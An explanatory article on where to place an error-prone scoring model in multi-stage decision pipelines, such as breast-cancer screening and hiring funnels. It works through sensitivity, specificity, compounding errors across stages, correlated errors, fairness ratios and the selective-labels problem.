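# Where to place a fallible model in a multi-stage decision pipeline

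## The places a model can take in a chain of decisions

Organisations make many of their decisions in stages. For example, an employer sifts applications before interviewing anyone, and a hospital sorts scans before a doctor reads them. The series of stages a case passes through before a final decision is called a *pipeline*. Cheap stages usually come first and handle every case, and expensive ones come later and handle what is left. Here, a model is software that scores how likely each case is to be one the organisation is looking for. It can be placed at nearly any point in the pipeline, and it will make some mistakes wherever it is placed.

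The same model can produce different results in different positions. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated one commercial system in three positions on the same 249,402 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each arrangement cut the reading work by about half. When the system replaced the first of two human readers, the share of cancers found did not measurably change. When it replaced the second reader, the share fell by 1.58%. When it took over the low-risk and high-risk scans and left the rest to people, the share rose by 1.33%.

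### A hiring funnel and a screening programme

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, describe the usual hiring funnel, in which people answer an advertisement, a generalist recruiter shortlists them from their application materials, and a hiring manager who knows the job interviews the shortlist and passes or fails each person. On the platform they studied, one advertisement for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applicants for 70 interview slots. A model could score the résumés before the recruiter reads them, conduct a first interview, add a report to each résumé, or review the recruiter's rejections.

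Germany's breast screening programme has more stages. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists reviews the case. If they are still suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened in the programme. Of these, 54,337 went to conference, 19,330 came back for tests, and 2,881 were found to have cancer. A model could run before the first reading, assist either radiologist, replace one of them, or check the scans that both have passed.

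Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, call a chain of this type a filtering pipeline: each stage answers yes or no, and only the cases with a yes go on. One no is enough to end a case, whereas a final yes needs a yes from every stage. (Inside the first German stage the rule is looser, since one suspicious reading out of two sends the scan on.)

### Two kinds of error

A *false negative* is a true case, such as a woman with cancer or a suitable applicant, that a stage turns away. A *false positive* is a case without the target condition that the stage flags or passes on. The German data supply counts of both. The software there tagged an examination as normal when it scored as highly unsuspicious. Treating every other examination as flagged gives this table:

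| | Cancer found | No cancer found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (not tagged normal) | 2,836 | 196,927 | 199,763 |
| Tagged normal | 45 | 262,010 | 262,055 |
| Total | 2,881 | 458,937 | 461,818 |

Four measures follow from it.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a stage correctly picks out: 2,836 of 2,881, or 98.4%.
- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it correctly turns away: 262,010 of 458,937, or 57.1%.
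- *Prevalence* is the share of true cases among all cases reaching the stage: 2,881 of 461,818, or 0.6%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 2,836 of 199,763, or 1.4%.

A stage can have a sensitivity of 98% and a positive predictive value of only 1.4% because cancer is rare among the women who reach it. Prevalence rises from about 6 per 1,000 at the first reading to 53 per 1,000 at the consensus conference and 149 per 1,000 among recalled women, so a flag from the same model would mean something different at each point. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the *cut-off*, the score above which the stage flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but produces more false positives.

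The 98.4% is probably too high, because the table includes only cancers the programme found. A tumour that the radiologists and the software all missed is among the 262,010 but not counted as a cancer.

In hiring, it is also harder to define a true case. Bower and colleagues point out that an applicant may have the skills for the job but a poor résumé because they had no one to advise them on writing it. A filter that identifies strong résumés perfectly will still reject that person, which is a false negative if a true case means someone who can do the job.

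### What a later stage can still repair

An error is *recoverable* if a later stage receives the case and has the means and authority to reverse the error. It is *unrecoverable* if the case has left the pipeline or no later stage remains.

The 45 cancers in the table show why the model's place matters. Radiologists found them because they still read the scans the model had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened had nobody read those scans. The model would have made the same mistakes at the same cut-off, but nobody would have found the 45 cancers. The effect on the whole programme would have been small, with a detection rate 16.7% above the comparison group's instead of 17.6%.

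In a filter, false positives at an early stage are easier to tolerate than false negatives, because later stages can spend time rejecting cases that were wrongly passed but cannot restore cases that were wrongly removed. Bower and colleagues note that if the first stage of a hiring process interviews one or two people from a minority group, the second can at most hire all of them, which may still leave the outcome unfair.

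### Six placements

There are several ways to sort these arrangements. In Bossuyt (2006), a new medical test can replace an existing test, serve as triage before it, or be an add-on to it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assisting a person, combining the person's and the model's predictions by a rule, and delegating each case to either the person or the model. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol's proposal, which divides radiology work into AI-first, doctor-first and case-allocation models. Sorting by who still sees the case after the model has run helps with tracing errors and gives six placements.

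An *early screen* is a model at the start of the chain whose negative result ends a case without human review. Some papers call it a gatekeeper. NICE, which assesses medical technologies for England's health service, describes a working example, the software DERM, which analyses close-up smartphone photographs of skin lesions. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the person leaves the urgent skin cancer pathway, with or without a second read by a health professional, depending on how the service uses it. Without that second read, people see only the cases the model has passed on, so they can't correct its false negatives. The cases that nobody has reviewed are *removed cases*. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews studies in which gatekeepers removed between 20% and 70% of examinations.

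A model can instead *re-order the queue*. The US federal regulation on radiology triage software (eCFR) describes a device that notifies clinicians of urgent images and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". People still see every case and reach their own finding. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes a simple version with two priority classes, in which doctors read flagged images before unflagged ones. This makes some patients wait longer. An urgent case that the model fails to flag waits behind all the flagged ones, including false alarms. The doctor may still diagnose it correctly but can't undo the delay.

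With a *late adviser shown with the case*, a person sees every case together with the model's output, then decides. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, calls this concurrent reading, meaning that the output is available at any time during the interpretation. The person can overturn the model every time, so both kinds of model error are recoverable in principle. But the person's opinion is no longer unaided, because people tend to judge too close to the first opinion they have seen (*anchoring*), and there is no record of what they would have concluded alone. If a reader accepts a wrong "normal" and no second reader follows, the missed case won't be caught.

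The same adviser can also be used after a *provisional decision*. In the FDA guidance this is second-reader use, where the doctor completes an ordinary interpretation and sees the output immediately afterwards. The doctor again sees everything and makes the final decision. This saves no reading time, since the doctor must first read each case in full, but if the service records the provisional decision, it can count how often the output changed a right answer into a wrong one. That is the error to watch for, because a doctor who correctly suspects a tumour and then withdraws the finding because the software marked nothing may have closed the case for good.

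A *safety net* checks only the cases a person has already judged negative and flags some for a second look. In the German programme, an alert with a suggested location in the image appeared after the radiologist had read a scan as unsuspicious, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the alert. A safety net therefore cannot correct people's false positives. A true case is missed if the person and the model both judge it negative, or if the model flags it and the person rejects the flag. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reported misses of the second kind in a related set-up, where the model replaced the second reader and people settled disagreements. Those people correctly overruled many false alarms, but they also overruled the model on some cancers that surfaced between screenings or at the next round.

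*Deferral* lets the model decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017) the model either predicts or outputs PASS, and training optimises the accuracy of the whole system, the person included. Nalisnick and colleagues set out the best possible rule when all mistakes cost the same. Writing *x* for the recorded features of a case, the system should hand it to the person when

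P(person is right | *x*) > P(model's most likely answer is right | *x*).

If the model has an 80% chance of being right on a case, the case goes to a person when people are right on 85% of such cases and stays with the model when they are right on 75%. The routing rule therefore has to identify where people do better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't do this when people rely on information the system doesn't have, such as what a doctor has learned from treating the patient for years. No person can overturn the model's answer on the cases it keeps, so false negatives and false positives are both final at that stage. In breast screening, false negatives do more damage, because a woman the model recalls by mistake still gets further tests, while a woman it clears by mistake goes home without them.

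Services combine these placements. The German software showed its "normal" tags alongside the case and added a safety net after the reader's decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) specified 17 ways to use one tool in a Scottish service. In the main one, the model replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader agreed not to recall, and was then used again as a safety net.

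### When "the human decides" is true on paper

An organisation can give people authority over every case even though they never consider most of them. In the second hiring experiment of Aka and colleagues, the platform assigned 25,536 applicants to a track with an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. It forwarded all of them to recruiters, who were free to shortlist anyone. But 19,133 never completed the interview, and in practice recruiters did not consider them. Of those who did, 287 received a "pass" label, and recruiters concentrated on this group, about 1% of the applicants, when filling their 35 places. The design was formally a late adviser, but it worked much more like an early screen.

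The number of applications pushes recruiters in this direction. Axios (2026) reports roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, and only 21% of surveyed recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates. Employers may not notice the shift. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that most of them believed their tools only supported a human decision.

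Radiology has a milder version of this problem. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no label. The tagged scans may have been easier to read, so the gap does not prove that radiologists paid less attention to them. In any pipeline, it is useful to count the cases in which a person opened the file and could realistically have reached the other answer.

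### What a designer has to settle, in order

The first consideration is how much harm each kind of error does. A missed cancer and a needless recall are very different harms, and a screening programme can at least try to weigh them against each other. In hiring, the balance depends on whose harm counts. More than 35 applicants in each arm of the experiment had a perfect résumé score, so an employer who loses one good candidate can probably find another, while the candidate bears the loss.

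Reviewing capacity limits which placements are possible. In the service that de Vries and colleagues studied, the safety net sent 1,345 of 10,889 women's scans for an extra look and raised the workload by 6%. A stricter cut-off would have reduced that increase to 4% but missed one of the 11 additional cancers. If reviewers don't have time to reach the end of a queue, re-ordering it has the same effect as screening out the last cases early.

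Third, an accurate model can be nearly useless as a check if it tends to make the same errors as people (*correlated errors*). Suppose radiologists miss ten cancers, and a model used as a safety net catches eight in ten cancers overall. It would catch about eight of the missed ones if its errors were unrelated to theirs, but perhaps only one or two if both tend to miss the same faint tumours.

Finally, the designer has to ask whether the outcomes of rejected cases ever become known. Most missed cancers are eventually found, though de Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three-year follow-up data that would reveal them. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles five months later, which showed who had found a new job but not who would have been good at the one they had applied for. Outcome data that exist only for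 cases an earlier decision let through are called *selective labels*. An employer with no other data cannot calculate the sensitivity of its first stage.

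## Calculating how errors compound from stage to stage

A stage's sensitivity and specificity describe only that stage's errors. To calculate the whole pipeline's errors, a designer also needs to know the rule that joins the stages and roughly how often two stages go wrong on the same case. The arithmetic is then short, and it shows why the same model, at the same cut-off, can work reasonably well as an early screen but very badly as a safety net.

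### Two rules for joining two stages

Under a *both-must-agree* rule, the final result is positive only if both stages return a positive. An early screen followed by a human reader works this way, because a negative from either one ends the case. Under an *either-may-flag* rule, one positive is enough. A safety net works this way if the service treats every case flagged by the model as a final positive.

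Write Se1 and Sp1 for the sensitivity and specificity of one stage and Se2 and Sp2 for those of the other. When both must agree, a true case gets past the first stage with probability Se1, and the second stage then picks out a share Se2 of the survivors. A case without the condition becomes a false positive, or false alarm, only if both stages wrongly pass it. So the pipeline as a whole has

Se = Se1 × Se2

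Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2).

When either may flag, the roles reverse. The pipeline misses a true case only if both stages miss it, and it correctly turns away a case without the condition only if both stages do:

Se = 1 − (1 − Se1)(1 − Se2)

Sp = Sp1 × Sp2.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for pairs of medical tests and extends them to any number. Losses build up quickly in a long chain. Three stages that each pick out 90% of the true cases reaching them keep only 73% overall. There are 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into one, but if both tests beat guessing, only three kinds of rule are worth considering: requiring both tests to be positive, requiring at least one to be positive, or relying on one test alone. Every other rule loses on sensitivity or specificity without gaining on the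 other.

The multiplication is valid only if the two stages err independently among the true cases, and also among the rest. For example, the doctor would have to be just as likely to miss the cancers the model missed as the ones it caught. This assumption is seldom exactly true, but it is a useful starting point.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive and 100 of them have the condition. A person working alone has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, so it misses few cases with the condition but flags two in five of those without it.

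The person alone finds 85 true cases, misses 15, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms.

If the model instead comes first, as an early screen, it passes 95 true cases and 3,960 others, so the person reads 4,055 cases instead of 10,000. The model also removes five true cases, which the person never sees. The person finds about 81 of the remaining 95 and misses 14, bringing the total to about 19 misses. The person raises 198 false alarms, because there are fewer chances to raise one, and the positive predictive value of the person's flags roughly doubles, from 15% to 29%. With the screen, the service finds about four fewer true cases, but the person does 5,945 fewer readings and raises 297 fewer false alarms.

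If the same model is instead used as a safety net, at the same cut-off and with every flag counted, the pipeline misses less than one true case on average. But the model also flags 40% of the 9,405 cases that the person had correctly turned away, which brings the total to 4,257 false alarms. The model adds about 264 false alarms for each extra true case it catches.

A stricter cut-off makes the safety net usable. Suppose raising the cut-off gives the model a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The net then catches nine of the person's 15 misses, leaving six. The pipeline produces 683 false alarms in total, and the net adds about 21 of them for each extra true case it catches. The same cut-off would be far too strict for an early screen, because it would remove 40 of the 100 true cases before anyone had looked at them.

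| Arrangement | Model's sensitivity and specificity | Human readings | True cases missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | none used | 10,000 | 15 | 495 |
| Early screen | 95%, 60% | 4,055 | 19 | 198 |
| Early screen | 60%, 98% | 258 | 49 | 10 |
| Safety net, every flag counts | 95%, 60% | 10,000 | 1 | 4,257 |
| Safety net, every flag counts | 60%, 98% | 10,000 | 6 | 683 |

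Each placement therefore needs its own cut-off. An early screen has to keep nearly all the true cases, because no later stage can raise the pipeline's sensitivity above the screen's own. A safety net checks a group in which true cases are very rare (here 15 in 9,420), so even a small false-positive rate produces many more false positives than there are true cases. A supplier's single recommended setting is unlikely to suit both placements.

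A designer can also work backwards from a target. If the service will tolerate 16 misses instead of 15, then 0.85 × Se must be at least 0.84, so the screen needs a sensitivity of at least 98.8%. The German breast-screening software came close, with a reported sensitivity of 98.4%.

Most services would have a second person check the cases a safety net flags, rather than count every flag as a positive. A case is then positive if the first person says so, or if the model and the second person both do. If the second person is as accurate as the first, the strict net sends 197 cases for a second look and ends with about seven misses and 504 false alarms. The loose net ends with three misses and 683 false alarms, but sends 3,776 cases for a second look. When Böttcher and colleagues searched for the best ways to combine three rapid COVID-19 tests, a rule of this form was among the few efficient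 ones. It would detect 84.6% of infections, against 74.8% for the most sensitive single test, with almost no false positives. Both that calculation and the second-look figures assume independent errors, but two doctors with the same training may well overlook the same things.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The general theory of these arrangements comes from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a *polyarchy*, two firms decide separately, so one can accept a project that the other rejects.

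If each evaluator accepts a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*², and a polyarchy with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so a polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, wherever one draws the line between them.

The working paper behind the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), offers an intuitive way to choose between the two structures. If both evaluators reviewed every project, the structures would differ only over projects with mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. So the polyarchy is better exactly when projects with mixed reviews are, on average, worth having.

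The same calculation works for the 10,000 cases. With the loose model, the person and the model disagree on about 18 true cases and 4,059 others. Flagging all of them makes sense only if a miss does at least 220 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the strict model, they disagree on 43 true cases and 673 others, and the break-even ratio falls to about 16. A cancer programme might well judge a miss to be 16 times as harmful as a false alarm, but it would need a strong reason to judge it 220 times as harmful.

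When evaluators' standards are fixed, as assumed so far, a pool with more bad projects favours the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz found that this conclusion reversed when they let evaluators choose their own standards. Firms in a polyarchy then become stricter than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck the projects they accept and because some of the projects they receive have already been rejected elsewhere. In a worked example where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy earned more whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. Comparing two placements of a model at the same cut-off can therefore favour the worse one.

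Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of each evaluation. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that their formulas also cover any number of judges and any required number of approvals, such as two out of three. A service can apply the two-out-of-three rule with fewer evaluations by having one person and the model judge every case and calling in a second person only when they disagree.

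In the running example, the loose model then needs 4,078 extra readings and gives about four misses and 401 false alarms. The strict model needs 716 extra readings and gives 12 misses and 44 false alarms. Both versions beat the person alone on both kinds of error, which neither of the two simple rules can do. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that such intermediate structures normally need more decision makers, and argues that combining people with AI can bring similar benefits at lower cost. How much of the gain remains in practice depends on whether the three judges make different mistakes.

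### When person and model miss the same cases

At the early screen's loose cut-off, the model misses five true cases, and the person would miss 15 if given everything to read. If the model's five are all among the person's 15, the pipeline misses 15 in total, and the screen adds no misses because the person would not have found those five anyway. If the two sets do not overlap, the pipeline misses 20. If the errors are independent, it misses 19, near the bad end of the range.

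Overlap has the opposite effect on a safety net. The strict net misses 40 of the 100 true cases. If all 15 of the person's misses are among those 40, the net catches nothing. If none of them are, it catches every one. The same reasoning gives limits for the false alarms:

| | No overlap | Independent errors | Greatest overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early screen (95%, 60%): misses | 20 | 19 | 15 |
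| Early screen: false alarms | 0 | 198 | 495 |
| Safety net (60%, 98%): misses | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Safety net: false alarms | 693 | 683 | 495 |

Böttcher and colleagues state these limits in general form, as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. The limits hold however the stages depend on one another, and narrowing them requires more information than the accuracy of each stage.

Between the limits, one extra number fixes the answer. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the formulas with a covariance term. If *c* is the covariance between the two results among true cases, then

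Se (both must agree) = Se1 × Se2 + *c*

Se (either may flag) = 1 − [(1 − Se1)(1 − Se2) + *c*].

A positive *c* means that the two stages agree on true cases more often than they would by chance. It raises the combined sensitivity of an early screen followed by a reader and lowers that of a safety net by the same amount. A second covariance, calculated among the cases without the condition, is used to adjust specificity.

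The person's and the model's errors can overlap simply because some cases are harder than others for both, even if the model doesn't imitate the person. Suppose that 80 of the 100 true cases are plain and 20 are faint. The person finds 95% of the plain ones and 45% of the faint ones, and the strict model finds 70% and 20%. Their overall sensitivities are still 85% and 60%, and their errors are independent within each type of case. But 11 of the person's 15 misses are faint cases, which the model is also bad at finding. As a safety net, the model therefore catches about five of the 15, instead of the nine it would catch if their errors were independent across all cases.

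This pattern appears in real tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,309 patients with symptoms who each took a stool test for hidden blood twice. The first test detected nine of the ten bowel cancers. If errors were independent, flagging patients who tested positive on either test should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and the repeat added 48 false alarms. Ten cancers are too few to measure the effect precisely (the 95% interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%), but the direction is what one would expect when the same person takes the same test twice.

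Böttcher and colleagues had more data, with results from nine rapid antibody tests, which form 36 pairs. Among infected people, a positive result on one test made a positive on the other about 40% more likely, on average, than if the tests were independent. For two tests that each detect 60% of infections, a link of that size would cut the share detected by at least one from 84% to about 69%. Among uninfected samples, the average link was close to zero. Two tests can therefore miss many of the same infections even when their false alarms hardly overlap.

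*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect on the second stage. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among cases the first called positive and less sensitive among those it called negative. The sensitivity a supplier measured on all cancers will therefore usually overstate how well a safety net detects the cancers radiologists have missed.

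Adding judges helps little if they share their errors. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a lasting bias plus random noise. If *k* judges have biases that correlate at ρ, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent judges would. For twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9, this equals 1.1 judges. Averaging also cuts random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than one judge but almost as biased. Shared errors also matter when a pipeline uses one model at two stages, for example to score résumés and then interviews, because the model's bias enters the result twice.

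The service therefore can't tell from two published accuracy figures whether a model will work as a safety net. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes that the person and the model have judged separately, and a count of the true cases both missed. Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish this kind of cross-tabulation, which is often missing even from studies that ran both tests on the same people.

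### What changes when two stages trade places

Suppose a case must pass both stages to be selected, each stage has a fixed cut-off, and neither judgment depends on which came first. Then swapping the stages doesn't change the final selection, because the same cases pass both. This holds for each individual case, so it remains true even if the stages' errors are correlated. If the person in the example reads all 10,000 cases first and passes 580 to the model, the pipeline still ends with about 81 true cases and 198 false alarms.

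The order of the stages affects the total cost, because the first stage handles every case and the second handles only what is left. *Sequential testing problem* (2025) reviews research on finding the cheapest order. When a case must pass both stages, the rule is to start with the stage that has the lowest cost per case eliminated, which is the cost of running it on one case divided by its probability of failing that case.

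To prove this for two stages, suppose stage A costs *a* per case and stage B costs *b*. A eliminates a share *q* of the cases if it goes first, and B eliminates a share *r* if it goes first. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *q*)*b* per case, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *r*)*a*. Running A first is therefore cheaper when *ra* < *qb*, or equivalently when *a*/*q* < *b*/*r*.

Say a human reading costs 100 units and a model run costs 1. The loose model eliminates 59% of cases, at 1.7 units per case eliminated, and the human reader eliminates 94%, at 106 units each. Putting the model first costs 415,500 units in total, against 1,000,580 for the reverse. Model-first is cheaper as long as a run costs less than 63% of a reading, which is true of almost any software. With three or more stages, ordering them by cost per case eliminated, lowest first, also requires the stages' results to be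 independent of one another.

If a flag from either stage is enough, testing stops at the first flag, so running the stage with the lowest cost per case flagged first is cheapest. Here too, that would put the model before the person. Using the model as a safety net deliberately gives up this saving so that a person reads each case unaided first.

Medical services have long used the both-must-agree version. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual practice in HIV testing, where a highly specific test confirms the positives from a highly sensitive one. Few people need the second test, so it can be slow and expensive. Screening in stages can similarly reduce the number of interviews in hiring. In Arbuzov's simulations, three interviewers who each hold a veto conduct about 1.45 interviews per applicant if the process stops at the first veto, while a panel that averages three scores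 needs three. The panel's hires are slightly better, with an average probability of success 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher.

#### Fixed quotas

Order does affect the final selection when a stage passes a set number of cases instead of everyone above a bar. Take four applicants, scored out of ten by a model and by a recruiter:

| Applicant | Model | Recruiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 6 |
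| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 8 |

With a passing score of 7 at both stages, B and C get through in either order. If instead the first stage keeps its top two and the second stage picks one of them, the order changes the result. When the model goes first, it keeps A and B, and the recruiter picks B without ever getting to consider C, the recruiter's favourite. When the recruiter goes first, C and D survive, and the model picks C.

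Quotas also make the cut-off depend on the pool. A service with capacity for 3,000 readings can't use the loose model unchanged, because it passes 4,055 cases. The service has to raise the cut-off until only 3,000 get through, which pushes sensitivity below 95% even though nobody chose to lower it. But a fixed cut-off can also perform poorly. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates competing for ten places while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Ranking the candidates captured 96% of the best achievable quality throughout, while a cut-off set in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because places stayed empty. Ranking fills the places even when too few candidates are good enough, which may suit an employer with ten vacancies but makes little sense for a clinic looking for disease.

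When capacity is the binding limit, it helps to choose all the cut-offs together. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (Woo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) does this for chemists who search large libraries for useful molecules. Its simulated pipeline has four models, which use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation per molecule. The method first estimates how the scores at all the stages vary together, because a cut-off on an early score that tracks the final score poorly rejects many good molecules. It then searches for the cut-offs that let the most molecules pass the final stage while keeping total computation across the stages within a set limit. Woo and colleagues report large savings in computation with almost no loss of accuracy. However, their method treats the last and most computationally demanding model as the truth, so a hospital or employer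 that copied it would be optimising agreement with its own final decision maker, even when that decision maker is wrong.

#### People and records

Order also matters when it changes how people judge. After the loose early screen, true cases make up 2.3% of what the person reads instead of 1%, and that change may make the person flag cases more or less readily. The 85% and 95% rates that the person achieved alone may then no longer apply.

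The order also affects which cases have a human opinion on record. The service has one for all 10,000 cases if the person goes first, but if the model goes first, it has none for the 5,945 removed cases, including the five true ones, unless it audits a sample of them. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that when later tests in a study depend on earlier results, accuracy estimates are generally biased if the analysis ignores that dependence.

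### Gaps between groups multiply

Differences between groups compound in the same way as missed cases. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups enter a three-stage hiring process, and each stage passes 50% of one group and 45% of the other, a ratio of 0.9. After three stages, 125 people remain from the first group and 91 from the second, so the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. A common US benchmark, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The process as a whole falls below that threshold even though each stage is above it. Three stages with equal ratios would each need a ratio of about 0.93 for the overall ratio to reach 0.8.

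This multiplication doesn't require the stages to be independent, as long as the rate at each stage counts only the people who reached it. But the ratio can change from stage to stage. If a stage is biased against a group, members of that group have to be better than others to get through, so those who do tend to be stronger. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, a biased stage admits the top 10% of a pool in which both groups are equally able. Those it admits from the disfavoured group have an average probability of success of 34%, against 18% for the favoured group. An unbiased later stage would pass the disfavoured group at a higher rate, recovering part of its earlier loss, while a later stage with the same bias would add to that loss.

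A process that is fair on average can still treat people very differently depending on where they apply. Arbuzov also simulated employers with three interviewers each, some leaning towards a group and some against it. The group's share of hires varied between employers by about a third of its share of applicants when the interviewers' leanings were unrelated, and by about half when all three interviewers at an employer leaned the same way. Whether the interviewers voted by average or by veto made little difference. Arbuzov has not estimated the size of such biases from any real panel.

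Bower and colleagues prove a multiplication rule for a narrower measure of fairness, which compares the share of *suitable* applicants selected from each group. Suppose the first stage passes suitable minority applicants at (1 + ε) times the majority's rate, and the second stage selects them at (1 + δ) times the majority's rate among those who got through. The whole pipeline then selects them at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate.

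Bower and colleagues illustrate the rule with 100 applicants, ten of them from a minority group, competing for 20 interviews and two jobs. With no adjustment, the expected number of minority hires is 0.2. Tripling the minority's relative chance at either the interview stage or the hiring stage raises it to 0.5. If the employer triples the chance at one stage and cuts it to a third at the other, the expected number is again 0.2. As with the cut-offs, the order makes no difference, although they suggest that the public may accept a preference in interviewing more readily than one in hiring.

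The proof requires the first stage to be fair to applicants who are suitable for the job, not just to those with strong résumés, and real first stages often fail this condition. Suppose two groups each have 100 suitable applicants, but 80 in the first group and 60 in the second have strong résumés. A filter that passes every strong résumé treats the groups identically by its own standard, but it lets through only three-quarters as many suitable people from the second group. Interviews that are fair to everyone who attends them won't change that ratio. An employer that checks each stage only against that stage's own criterion will miss the gap.

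## Finding errors among the cases a model removes

In the 10,000-case example, an early screen at the loose cut-off removes 5,945 cases unread, including five true ones. Suppose the service later learns the outcome of every case it did read. It then knows of 95 true cases, all of which the model passed, so it calculates the model's sensitivity from its own records as 100%. At the strict cut-off, the model removes 40 true cases and passes 60, but the calculated sensitivity is still 100%. Any early screen gets a perfect score on this measure because the service records a true case only if the model passed it.

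Other figures also improve, including the person's workload and the positive predictive value of their flags. The only warning sign is that the service finds about 81 true cases instead of 85, but chance alone makes a count of that size vary by about nine from one batch to the next.

The service's records alone are compatible with any sensitivity from 1.6% (if all 5,945 removed cases are true cases) to 100% (if none are). The service can narrow that range by making assumptions about the removed cases or by examining some of them.

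### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term *selective labels* for such outcome data in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

Outcomes are missing only for the cases a screen removes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved. Likewise, a service with an early screen can use its records to test a stricter cut-off, because it has outcomes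 for the extra cases that would be removed, but it can't test a looser one, because it has no outcomes for the extra cases that would be let through.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made use of this one-sidedness in a study of 758,027 New York defendants. Which judge hears a case there is close to random, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues call the resulting method *contraction*:

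1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. Their outcomes are known.
2. Let the model jail some of them, riskiest first, until its jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge.
3. Compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear in court with the stricter judge's actual results.

Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3%. This comparison doesn't require guessing what any jailed person would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that the model could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people overall. That estimate is less secure because it involves releasing people the judges had jailed. They estimated how those people would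 have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released, which is only valid if the judges weren't acting on something missing from the data, such as a defendant's demeanour. They found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information.

Contraction needs some decision makers to be more lenient than others, so that the lenient ones' cases show what the others missed. A model with one cut-off applies the same rule to every case, so it provides no such comparison. The standard statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable even for human decisions, because people never let through the cases they find easy to reject. A fixed cut-off always violates it, because no case below the cut-off can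 receive a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs an assumption of this kind for its exact estimates, and can offer only partial answers when the decision maker may have seen information missing from the records.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have studied the same problem since at least 1983 under the name *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

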